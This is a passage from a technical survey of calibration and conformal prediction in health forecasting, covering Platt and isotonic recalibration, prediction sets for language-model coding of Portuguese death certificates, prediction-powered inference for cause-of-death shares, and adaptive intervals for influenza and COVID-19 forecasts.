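Calibration improved less clearly. The linear pool had been too wide in the training seasons, and the beta correction narrowed it. In the test seasons, outcomes fell too often in the upper part of the corrected forecasts, more so at longer horizons. All the methods forecast too low in 2017–18, one of the most severe seasons in recent years. Wattanachit and colleagues point out that the wide, uncorrected pool was more likely to include such a winter. A hospital more concerned about missing a severe season than about a vague forecast could reasonably prefer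 the uncorrected pool, despite its worse average score.

One response is to update the correction every week instead of waiting for more seasons. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) raise a quantile slightly when the latest outcome exceeds it and lower it slightly otherwise. For the 0.9 quantile, the upward step is nine times the downward one, so the steps balance when one outcome in ten lies above it. When they applied the method to 15 teams' state-level forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, calibration improved for every team at all four weekly horizons, and the quantile loss stayed about the same or improved slightly. The method is related to conformal prediction. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a quantile can still be too low for several weeks in a row while deaths are rising.

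### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

For a classifier, recalibration is a function that turns a raw score into a better probability. Researchers estimate it on a calibration set of labelled cases that the model didn't train on. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1/(1 + e^(As + B))

Here s is the raw score, often expressed as log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)). A sets the spread of the scores, and B shifts them all up or down.

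*Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports a random forest that predicted an average five-year risk of death of 22.9% in a group of Chinese patients, but only 9.1% died. The fitted correction multiplies the log-odds by 1.460 and subtracts 0.731, which corresponds to A = −1.460 and B = 0.731. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, which the correction changes to −2.76, a risk of 6%. A score of 50% becomes 32%, but 80% only falls to 78%. The correction lowers most risks substantially and spreads them further apart.

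Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). If four equal groups of patients, in order of rising score, have disease rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%, the method merges the second and third groups because their rates are out of order, and gives both their average, 25%. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains.

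Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs by one number, T. In the earlier example, doubling a raw output from 2 to 4 raised a score from 0.88 to 0.98, and a temperature of 2 would reverse this. The method never changes which label has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. For the same reason, it can't move a two-class score across 0.5, so it couldn't repair the earlier classifier whose score of 0.8 meant a risk of 7.5% in a population with little disease. Platt scaling could repair it by subtracting 3.89 from all the log-odds.

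*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Unlike calibration error, this score also penalizes a model that gives every patient the average risk. Smooth curves generally beat step functions such as isotonic regression, which can give patients with different raw scores the same risk. For boosted trees, random forests and similar models on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the raw scores. For neural networks that classify images, more than 80% of the methods did better than the raw scores. A team with a boosted-tree model should therefore check its calibration before deciding to correct it.

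### Recalibrated risk scores in use

A rule such as "refer if the risk exceeds 5%" works as intended only if the risks are calibrated, as *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* argues for a tuberculosis test based on cough recordings. Studies often measure calibration by expected calibration error, which groups patients by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and observed rate.

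*An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* tested whether recalibration still works on later data. Carbapenems are antibiotics reserved for serious infections, and Klebsiella is a common cause of hospital infections. The team fitted boosted trees and Platt scaling to records from 2014–2024, then applied both unchanged to 1,021 records from the same centre in 2025. On the 2025 records, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error only from 0.080 to 0.076, and the scores remained far too extreme. The team estimated that a recalibrated score of 95% corresponded to a resistance rate of about 73%.

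Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.892. The classifications did change, because the team's cut-off fell at a different point in that order. The recalibrated model found about 146 of the 207 resistant cases instead of 122, and raised about 86 false alarms instead of 51. A laboratory could have got the same classifications by lowering the threshold on the raw scores, so the change is not evidence that the probabilities improved.

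Recalibration can also worsen a model that is already well calibrated. In *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, boosted trees had a calibration error of 0.0145 on 2,808 test cases. Isotonic regression, fitted on a separate 1,638 cases, reduced it to 0.0123, but Platt scaling increased it to 0.0238. The form of Platt scaling may be the cause, since Berta and colleagues found that the method did much better on log-odds than on probabilities.

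The correction did still work in a later period in *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, which predicts missed dental appointments. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.057, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.052. The model was a logistic regression whose raw scores were much worse calibrated than the asthma model's, which left more room for improvement.

### Correct averages and wrong individual risks

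After recalibration, the average predicted risk in the lung cancer study was 9.1%, the same as the observed rate. A logistic regression with an intercept always reproduces the average outcome in the data it was fitted to, so this match does not prove that the correction fully removed the bias, contrary to the study's conclusion. Testing the correction on other Chinese patients would show whether it works, and checking separate groups would show for whom it works.

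A recalibration function uses only the score, so it can't correct errors that cancel out among people with the same score. Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to 100 smokers, of whom 50 have the disease, and to 100 non-smokers, of whom 10 have it. Overall, 60 of the 200 people have the disease, so the score is calibrated and none of the three methods will change it. But it is still 20 points too low for the smokers and 20 points too high for the non-smokers.

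The correction needs more information than the score to separate the two groups. The three-week window in the influenza study adds the time of year, and Rumack and colleagues note that it can therefore make forecasts more informative as well as better calibrated. A hospital could fit one curve for smokers and another for non-smokers, but each curve would rest on half as many cases, and the estimates would become less reliable with every further division by age, sex or district.

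## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage: coding causes of death

Conformal prediction turns the scores of any trained model into prediction sets that contain the right label with at least a chosen probability, as long as the new case is exchangeable with older cases whose labels are known. Recalibration can make a model's probabilities more accurate, but it offers no such guarantee for a new case. With prediction sets, medical coders, who read death certificates and record a cause for each death, can choose from a few candidates instead of searching through thousands.

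### Language models that code death certificates

Coders take their codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a hierarchy that the World Health Organization maintains. For example, Chapter IV covers endocrine and metabolic diseases, block E11 within it is type 2 diabetes, and the full code E11.6 adds a kind of complication. Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, trained language models to assign these codes to death certificates from Portugal. They used 843,103 certificates from 2014 to mid-2021, to which human coders had assigned 3,644 different codes, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

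Their preferred model is a version of Meta's LLaMA with a billion parameters. It is small enough to run on local servers, which is necessary because the data are confidential. The model writes out the description of a code piece by piece, and a program blocks any piece that can't lead to a valid description. The team generated ten answers for each certificate and computed each answer's average log-probability per piece of text. They divided these averages by a temperature of 0.01, which magnifies small differences, and converted the results to probabilities that sum to 1. Averages of −0.10 and −0.12, for instance, become 88% and 12%. Any code not among the ten answers gets a probability of zero.

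On the 84,292 test certificates, the model chose the right full code 80.6% of the time, the right block 85.7% and the right chapter 92.5%. A more conventional classifier built from the same LLaMA model got 81.1% of full codes right. The generative model's accuracy was 90.7% for cancers but 44.1% for external causes such as accidents. In many of its errors, the predicted and correct codes were closely related, for example a specific code and the "unspecified" code in the same block.

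These figures may be somewhat optimistic for live use. The inputs included annotations, and according to the dataset's description, the medical coders wrote at least some of them. If the coders wrote these annotations while choosing the code, a new certificate would not have them yet.

Even at 80.6% accuracy, about one code in five is wrong, and the codes alone don't show which. A French system that Coutinho and colleagues describe computes a confidence value for each certificate and sends those with low confidence to human coders. Conformal prediction can tie the confidence cut-off to a stated error rate.

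### From scores to a set of codes

Coutinho and colleagues followed a tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Take a calibration set of n labelled cases that the model has not seen, and give each an error score. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
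3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label, and include each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration certificates and α = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every code with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the model assigns a certificate probabilities of 0.70 for heart attack, 0.20 for chronic heart disease and 0.06 for heart failure, the set contains heart attack and chronic heart disease. If it assigns another certificate a probability of 0.97 for lung cancer, the set contains only lung cancer.

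The calibration set has a minimum size. With eight certificates and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set has to include every code. A 99% coverage target needs at least 99 certificates.

### Why coverage follows from exchangeability

The coverage guarantee follows from ranking the new certificate's score for its correct code together with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the certificates are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a rank of 90 or less with probability 90/100. When it does, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the correct code is in the set. The set can be built without knowing the correct code because it includes every code whose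 score is no higher than that calibration score.

In general the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, the shape of the errors or the number of codes. A bad model gets the same coverage with larger sets. If the scores were random numbers, each of the 3,644 codes would enter a set with probability 0.9, and the average set would hold about 3,280 codes. Set size therefore matters here, as width does for prediction intervals.

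The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn. Once the team has its 99 certificates, the threshold is fixed, and its true coverage may be above or below 90%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of this coverage, which for this example is a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 calibration certificates, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a team draws a calibration set that gives coverage well below 90%.

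Measuring coverage on new certificates adds more random error. With 99 calibration certificates and 100 new ones, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a result of 85% would not be good evidence of a fault.

### What the sets mean for coders' workload

Coutinho and colleagues set α at 0.1 to target 90% coverage. The large majority of certificates then received a single code, and the generating model and the classifier produced sets of similar size at the same coverage.

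Some certificates must still have more than one code in their set, because a set holds at least two when it contains the right code but the model's top choice is wrong. If the top choice is right 80.6% of the time and the sets reach 90% coverage, this happens for at least 9.4% of certificates. In a half-year with 57,000 certificates, about as many as in late 2021, coders would have to choose the code for at least about 5,400, or roughly 200 a week.

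A 95% target would raise the minimum to 14.4%, and the team found much larger sets at lower values of α. One reason may be that the model generated only ten answers per certificate. A correct code missing from these answers has a probability of zero and, with the simple score above, an error score of 1. If this happens for more than 5% of the calibration certificates, the threshold for 95% coverage is 1 and every set contains all 3,644 codes. Generating more answers per certificate would help but take more computing.

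The 90% coverage is an average over all prediction sets, so fewer than 90% of the single codes may be right. If coders reviewed only the certificates with several codes, the wrong single codes would go straight into the statistics. Coders could check a random sample of the single codes to estimate how many are wrong.

The extra codes can also slow coders down, and an implausible cause of death might mislead someone in a hurry. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three conformal methods on three neural networks, comparing the prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included unlikely ones too. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that the model could later be trained to choose the final code from its own set, but the coverage guarantee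 would not carry over to that single choice.

The coders who tried software prototypes with the model's suggestions told the team that these were easy to work with and improved efficiency. These impressions are encouraging, but a trial that timed coders with and without the prediction sets would be more informative. The Directorate-General of Health, which codes Portugal's certificates, is considering both having people review the suggestions and using the model's output directly as approximate statistics.

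The biggest threat to the coverage guarantee is change over time. When the team tested the model on deaths from the last six months of 2021, after the training period, accuracy for full codes fell to 74.7%. For circulatory diseases it fell from 78.4% to 69.6%. Later certificates are not exchangeable with earlier ones if doctors' wording, coding practice or the mix of causes has changed. If the prediction sets had still included the right code for another 9.4% of certificates, coverage would have been about 84%. Coders could fix this by recalibrating every few months on recently coded certificates, without retraining the model. Later sections cover conformal methods that adjust continuously, and coverage for rare causes and other subgroups.

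### Several coughs from one person

Each death has one certificate, so the certificate is a natural unit for calibration. In other data, the unit is easier to get wrong. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* used 9,772 half-second cough recordings from 1,105 adults at clinics in seven countries, almost nine per person. Recordings from one person tend to have similar scores because the throat, microphone, room and state of health are the same.

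In an extreme case, a calibration set has 100 recordings, 20 from each of five people, and each person's recordings all have the same score. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which belongs to the person with the highest score. A sixth person's score falls at or below that threshold with probability 5/6, or about 83%, which is short of the 90% target. Counting people instead of recordings gives n = 5, which is too few for a 90% target unless every set includes both labels. Those sets would meet the target but be useless for screening.

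Another error is to put the same person's coughs in both the calibration and the test data. The measured coverage then applies to new coughs from people in the calibration data, but a clinic needs coverage for new people.

The study avoided both problems by averaging the predicted probabilities over each person's coughs, calibrating on those averages, and using different people for training, calibration and testing. The table gives the results for two models, logistic regression and boosted trees. Each prediction set contains "tuberculosis", "no tuberculosis" or both.

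| Inputs | Target | Achieved coverage | People with a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough sounds | 90% | about 90% | 56–57% |
| Cough sounds | 95% | about 95% | 36–40% |
| Cough sounds and clinical data | 90% | about 91% | 68–69% |
| Cough sounds and clinical data | 95% | about 96% | 48–49% |

Coverage was close to the target in every case, and clinical data such as age, weight and fever made the sets more informative. Still, at the 90% level almost a third of people received both labels and would need another recording or a sputum test.

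A set with both labels is always right, so every miss falls on someone with a single label. In these results, coverage was 90% and 56% of people got a single label, so about 18% (10/56) of the single labels were wrong. The accuracy the study reported for these people was slightly lower than this implies, at 78% for the logistic regression and 74% for the trees, probably because it scored a yes-or-no prediction with a separate cut-off. A clinic that took "90% coverage" to mean that 90% of single labels were right would be too confident.

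### Why sets for single deaths give no interval for a mortality rate

Health ministries mostly use coded death certificates to estimate the share of deaths from each cause, but prediction sets don't provide an interval for that share. Suppose that among 100,000 deaths, 3,500 have a set containing only stroke and another 2,500 have a set containing stroke and other codes. If every set contained the right code, the share of deaths from stroke would be between 3.5% and 6.0%. But with 90% coverage, about 10,000 sets don't contain the right code, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that these errors cancel. The share could be as high as 16% if all of those deaths were strokes, or zero if all 3,500 stroke-only sets were wrong.

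Simply counting the model's codes is no better. If the model assigns 4,000 of the 100,000 deaths to a cause, the usual formula gives 4.0% ± 0.1 percentage points. That interval reflects only chance variation in which deaths occurred, as if every code were correct. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) warn in *VA-Calibration* that with more deaths, such estimates become very precise but remain biased.

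Coutinho and colleagues estimated the weekly shares of four groups of causes, including COVID-19, in late 2021, and had a slightly lower error when they added up probabilities than when they counted top codes. For example, three certificates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 for influenza add 1.5 deaths to the total, whereas counting top codes might add 1. However, the sum is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, and this method doesn't give an interval.

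### Correcting the count with an audit

Prediction-powered inference combines the model's codes for all deaths with a small audit, in which experts establish the true cause for a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average and subtract its average error in the audit:

estimate = (mean of f over all N deaths) − (mean of f − Y over the n audited deaths)

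Here f is 1 if the model assigns the death to the cause and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for the true cause. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

Suppose the model codes 4.0% of 100,000 deaths to the cause, and an audit of another 1,000 deaths finds 10 that the model missed and 4 that it assigned wrongly. The model's average error is (4 − 10)/1,000, or −0.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6%. The variance of the errors is about 0.014, and the formula gives ± 0.7 points. If the model coded 40 of the audited deaths to the cause, the true number in the audit is 40 − 4 + 10 = 46.

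| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes alone | 4.0% | ± 0.1 points |
| Audit alone | 4.6% | ± 1.3 points |
| Both combined | 4.6% | ± 0.7 points |

Combining the predictions with the audit gives a more precise estimate than the audit alone because the model's errors, f − Y, vary less than the true labels, Y. For a rare cause, the variance of Y is close to the share of deaths from that cause, here 46 in 1,000, while the variance of f − Y is close to the share of deaths the model misclassifies, here 14 in 1,000. The predictions therefore help as long as the missed and false cases together are fewer than the deaths actually due to the cause.

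An audit without the model would need about 3,060 deaths to reach ± 0.7 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labelled cases needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between prediction and truth. R² is 0.69 in this example, which suggests an audit of about 950 deaths, close to the 1,000 assumed here.

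With a poor model, the original method can give a wider interval than the audit alone. If the audit had found 30 missed and 30 false cases, the interval would be ± 1.5 points, compared with ± 1.3 from the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the model.

The correction depends on how the audit was done. According to Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the audited cases must come from the same population as the others, and the model must have been trained on different data. Certificates that coders review because their prediction sets contain several codes are harder than average, so they can't serve as the audit without reweighting. If the audited certificates were also in the training data, the model would make unusually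 few errors on them and the correction would be too small. When Song and colleagues reused the training data in an example on house prices, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

Rare causes remain difficult. If a cause accounts for one death in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 deaths will probably include none from that cause, and may well find no errors either. The formula then returns a very narrow interval, as if the model were perfect. It would be safer to pool rare codes into blocks or chapters, or to audit more of the certificates that the model flags as possible cases and weight them accordingly.

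### Verbal autopsies

In many countries most people die outside the health system, and no doctor writes a certificate. Interviewers instead ask relatives about the illness, and a doctor or an algorithm infers the cause from this verbal autopsy. Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, applied prediction-powered inference to the free-text part of such interviews. Their data, collected in 2005 at six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, included validated causes of death, which they grouped into five broad categories.

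They trained models on five sites, predicted causes of death at the sixth, and then estimated how cause of death varied with age. They kept the true cause for 20% of the deaths at the sixth site and used predictions for the other 80%. In Uttar Pradesh, the four models they examined most closely were right for 60% to 75% of deaths, and GPT-4 did best. When they treated the predictions as true, the estimated effects of age were clearly wrong for two of the models. After the correction, the estimates for all four agreed with those from the true causes.

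More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better estimates. A simple method that copies the label of similar narratives had the lowest F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases and false positives) of the models tested, but its uncorrected age effects were closer to the truth than those of two models with higher scores. Running GPT-4 cost $3,000, while the simple methods cost almost nothing. Fan and colleagues conclude that a small sample of good local labels is essential whichever model a team uses. However, they compared the corrected estimates only with estimates from all the true causes and from the uncorrected predictions. A comparison with estimates from the 20% of true causes alone would have shown how much the predictions added.

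Without a local audit, researchers have to take error rates from elsewhere. Pramanik and colleagues use data from a surveillance project in seven countries in Africa and South Asia, where experts established the causes of children's deaths with tissue samples and laboratory tests. They estimated how often each algorithm confuses one cause with another, using the children who also had a verbal autopsy, and they correct counts from other surveys with these rates.

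Suppose an algorithm recognizes 80% of malaria deaths and wrongly assigns 10% of other deaths to malaria. If it codes 24% of deaths as malaria, the true share p satisfies 0.24 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), so p is 20%. If it wrongly assigned only 5% of other deaths to malaria, p would be about 25%. The error rates are estimated from limited data, so Pramanik and colleagues give them a posterior distribution, which makes the interval for p wider than the one from raw counts.

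Prediction-powered inference estimates the net error among the deaths being studied, while this method assumes that the error rates at the surveillance sites also apply to the survey. The team estimates separate rates for each of the seven countries and one combined set for all others, so the assumption is weakest in countries without a surveillance site. Even a small sample of tissue diagnoses from such a country would help check the assumption, and if the sample were random, prediction-powered inference could use the same deaths.

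## Intervals that adapt as an epidemic changes: influenza and COVID-19

The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the weeks of an epidemic are not exchangeable. Morris gave this reason for not trying the method on influenza, noting that each season has its own difficulties. Other researchers have adapted conformal prediction to data that arrive week by week. Most of their methods adjust the interval after each outcome, as Ding and colleagues did with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. These methods likewise guarantee only average coverage over a long series of forecasts.

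### Why the weeks of an epidemic are not exchangeable

Suppose a forecaster wants 90% intervals and has 19 weekly errors from June to October, all between 1 and 20 admissions. The conformal threshold is the 18th smallest error, say 17, so each interval extends 17 admissions on either side of the forecast. In December the epidemic grows and the errors rise to between 60 and 100. Every interval misses the actual count, so coverage is 0% instead of 90%. The proof of coverage assumes that the newest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, but while an epidemic grows, the newest error is usually the largest.

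Forecast errors in neighbouring weeks also resemble each other. A model that forecasts too low this week because a new strain spreads unusually fast will probably forecast too low next week as well. Even if the calibration data include several winters and the average coverage is right, misses tend to occur in consecutive weeks.

According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), statisticians have extended conformal prediction to several departures from exchangeability, but these extensions fail when the shift is unknown and may be large. The remaining option is an online version that guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream of data. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) explain in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that, without assumptions, an interval with guaranteed coverage in one particular week would have to be infinitely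 wide.

### A working error rate that moves after every forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the online version. The forecaster takes a percentile of past errors as usual, but replaces the target error rate α with a working rate that changes after every outcome:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (α − err)

Here err is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss moves the working rate from 0.1 to 0.055, and a hit moves it to 0.105. After the miss, the forecaster uses the 94.5th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th, so the next interval is wider. One miss lowers the rate by as much as nine hits raise it, which matches the target of one miss in ten.

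The rule works with any forecasting model. If the model already produces quantiles, as Flusion does, the forecaster can measure error as the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the model's interval, counted as negative if the outcome falls inside. For an interval of 100 to 200, an outcome of 230 scores 30 and an outcome of 170 scores −30. The forecaster then moves both ends outwards by the chosen percentile of these scores, or inwards if that percentile is negative. An interval that was wider in January than in October stays wider after this adjustment.

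A large step size makes the intervals adapt quickly, but their width swings from week to week. A very small one leaves them much as they would be without the rule. The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their main test, on daily swings in share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage of their 90% intervals stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage of intervals with a fixed error rate did not. They had thousands of trading days of data, but an influenza forecaster gets about 30 weeks a winter.

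### What the guarantee is worth in one season

After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. The bound holds for any data, because the working rate can't go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and can't hit. Each miss and each hit moves the rate by a fixed amount, so the rate can stay within these limits only if misses and hits eventually balance.

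The table shows the bound for a target and starting rate of 0.1.

| Number of forecasts | Step of 0.05 | Step of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one season) | 0.63 | 6.03 |
| 150 (five seasons) | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

After 30 weeks with the larger step, any coverage from 27% to 100% satisfies the bound, so it guarantees little within one season. A thousand weekly forecasts would take more than 30 winters. With the smaller step, the bound excludes no level of coverage even after five seasons.

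The same reasoning gives a stricter limit on misses alone. If each outcome is known before the next forecast, a forecaster who starts with a working rate of 0.1 and a step of 0.05 can have at most five misses in 30 weeks. But the method stays within this limit by producing useless intervals. Three misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.1 to −0.035, which makes the next seven intervals infinitely wide. A forecaster can cap the width, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the capped version has no coverage guarantee.

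Bad intervals can also have good average coverage. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, describe a forecaster who alternates between intervals of zero and infinite width, achieving 50% coverage but giving no information. Critics of adaptive conformal inference made a milder objection, that its coverage may come only from correcting past mistakes, with intervals that are too narrow one week and too wide another. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, responded with a version that runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those with the lowest recent quantile loss. It reacts faster to abrupt changes than versions that weight old and new errors equally. In tests on COVID-19 case counts and share prices, they report that it adapted well and did not oscillate in this way.

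### Adaptive intervals around FluSight forecasts

Susmann and colleagues put adaptive intervals around point forecasts from more than a dozen FluSight models, which predicted the national rate of influenza-like illness one week ahead. They used the 2010–11 season as a warm-up and measured coverage over the following six seasons. They worked with logarithms to keep the intervals above zero.

They compared four variants of the method. AgACI and FACI run several copies of the rule with different step sizes and give more weight to the ones that perform better. SF-OGD (scale-free online gradient descent) adjusts the interval's width directly instead of the working error rate. SAOCP also adjusts the width directly, using several copies that each run for a limited time.

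Every variant's coverage was within 10 percentage points of the target for every forecasting model, at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. SF-OGD did best, with coverage errors close to zero throughout. Interval widths were similar, though SAOCP's intervals were slightly narrower and changed more from week to week. The 80% intervals had average widths of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, a width of 0.5 around a forecast of 3% gives an interval from 2.3% to 3.9%.

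These are good results for a method that uses only point forecasts and past errors. But a 10-point shortfall in coverage is large for a 95% interval, since it would triple the number of misses. The coverage is also averaged over six winters, so a forecaster with 94% coverage in five of them and 70% in the sixth would still reach 90%, even though the sixth might be the severe one.

The charts for one of the models show that its forecasts were too low for much of 2011–12, and the intervals widened in response. Because the intervals were symmetric, their lower ends became unrealistically low, although all the errors were on the upper side. This happened again as the 2012–13 epidemic grew. Adjusting the upper and lower ends separately, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for COVID-19 deaths, avoids this problem.

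The ranking of the variants may not hold in an unusual season. Susmann and colleagues also simulated a series whose standard deviation jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through. The intervals from SF-OGD and SAOCP then covered too few outcomes, while those from AgACI and FACI stayed near the target coverage. The researchers had tuned the methods on data from before the jump, as a forecaster would have to do before a new pandemic strain appeared.

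### Predicting the next error

A forecaster can also try to widen the interval before a miss happens. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted a method from control engineering, called conformal PID control, that combines three corrections. The first widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. The second depends on the running total of excess misses, and grows sharply if the total becomes large. The third comes from a separate model, a scorecaster, which predicts the size of the next error.

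They applied it to four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Their scorecaster used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so it could learn from errors elsewhere. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times and the corrected intervals three times. Three misses are close to the expected two, but ten weeks in one state are a small test. The team warns that a scorecaster can make intervals more erratic when the errors contain no predictable pattern.

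*Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (Li and Rodríguez, 2025) replaces the scorecaster with a neural network that predicts several percentiles of the next error at once. The network's inputs are past errors, whether past intervals contained the true value, and optionally other data such as web searches. A small correction based on the recent miss rate provides the usual long-run coverage guarantee.

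Predicting all the percentiles together also helps prevent crossing quantiles, which can occur when a rule adjusts each interval separately. FluSight asks for both a 95% and a 98% interval. If their working error rates are at their targets of 0.05 and 0.02, and the outcome falls outside the 95% interval but inside the 98% one, a step of 0.05 lowers the first rate to 0.0025 and raises the second to 0.021. Next week's "95%" interval will then be wider than the "98%" one. In the influenza test, every forecast from conformal PID control had at least one interval out of order. Sorting fixed the order but made the calibration much worse.

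The tests covered influenza-like illness in three seasons starting in 2021–22 and COVID-19 hospitalizations in 2021–22, one to four weeks ahead. Li and Rodríguez measured calibration as the average gap between nominal and observed coverage over many coverage levels. Their method had the smallest gap on both diseases at every horizon, and the best WIS. One week ahead, the gap was 0.055 for COVID-19 and 0.104 for influenza, so coverage of the influenza intervals was still off by about ten percentage points on average.

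In another test, the network had only the ten weeks before the 2021–22 season to learn from. Its average gap fell below 0.1 early in the season, while the gaps of the other methods were still large in week ten. The other methods need a run of errors for each place before they can adjust, but the network can use errors from other regions. This could be useful early in an outbreak if relevant data from other places are already available.

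One reason to read the comparison cautiously is that Li and Rodríguez ran conformal PID control without its scorecaster, the part that anticipates errors. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the neural network predicts errors better than a simpler scorecaster. Li and Rodríguez argue that a scorecaster breaks the coverage guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for any scorecaster with bounded predictions, as long as the second correction is in place.

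The other reason is how the network is trained. One part of its loss penalizes a miss when the recent miss rate is above the target, and penalizes a hit when the rate is at or below it. The network therefore learns to follow a run of hits with an interval narrow enough to miss. This brings average coverage closer to the target, but an interval trained to miss doesn't help a hospital. When the team removed this part and a related penalty on width, the calibration gap for influenza rose from 0.104 to 0.154, but the WIS improved slightly, from 0.134 to 0.128. Li and Rodríguez also acknowledge that their intervals were wider than those of other methods on a few datasets and that results can depend heavily on the settings.

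### The largest recent error: COVID-19 deaths in US counties

A year before adaptive conformal inference appeared, Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, Berkeley, used a simpler approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts* forecasts cumulative deaths in more than 3,100 counties up to two weeks ahead. The team distrusted intervals that depend on an assumed model of the epidemic. The 95% intervals from an early model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had contained only 27% to 51% of daily state death counts between March 29 and April 2, 2020.

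Their point forecast was a weighted average of an exponential curve, fitted to all counties together, and a straight line through each county's last few days. They built the interval in three steps:

1. For each of the last five days, compare the recorded count with the forecast for that day, and express the error as a percentage of the forecast.
2. Take the largest of the five percentages.
3. Extend the new forecast by that percentage in both directions, but never let the lower end fall below the latest recorded count.

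If the five errors were 4%, 7%, 10%, 6% and 5% and the new forecast is 200 deaths, the interval runs from 180 to 220. If the county has already recorded 185 deaths, the lower end rises to 185.

This method assumes exchangeability for only six errors, the last five and the new one. If they are exchangeable, the new error is the largest with probability 1/6, so coverage is 5/6, or about 83%. To check the assumption, the team ranked the six errors each day. Under exchangeability, each should have an average rank of 3.5, and in most of the counties they examined, the averages were close to that. Errors measured in deaths instead of percentages failed the check because they grew along with the epidemic. A ten-day window also failed. The team acknowledges that passing the check does not prove exchangeability. An error that ranked first half the time and last the other half would also average 3.5.

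The table shows average coverage and, in the last column, the median width for counties with at least ten deaths.

| Horizon | All counties, April 11 to May 10 | All counties, May 11 to June 20 | Counties with at least ten deaths | Width as a share of recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
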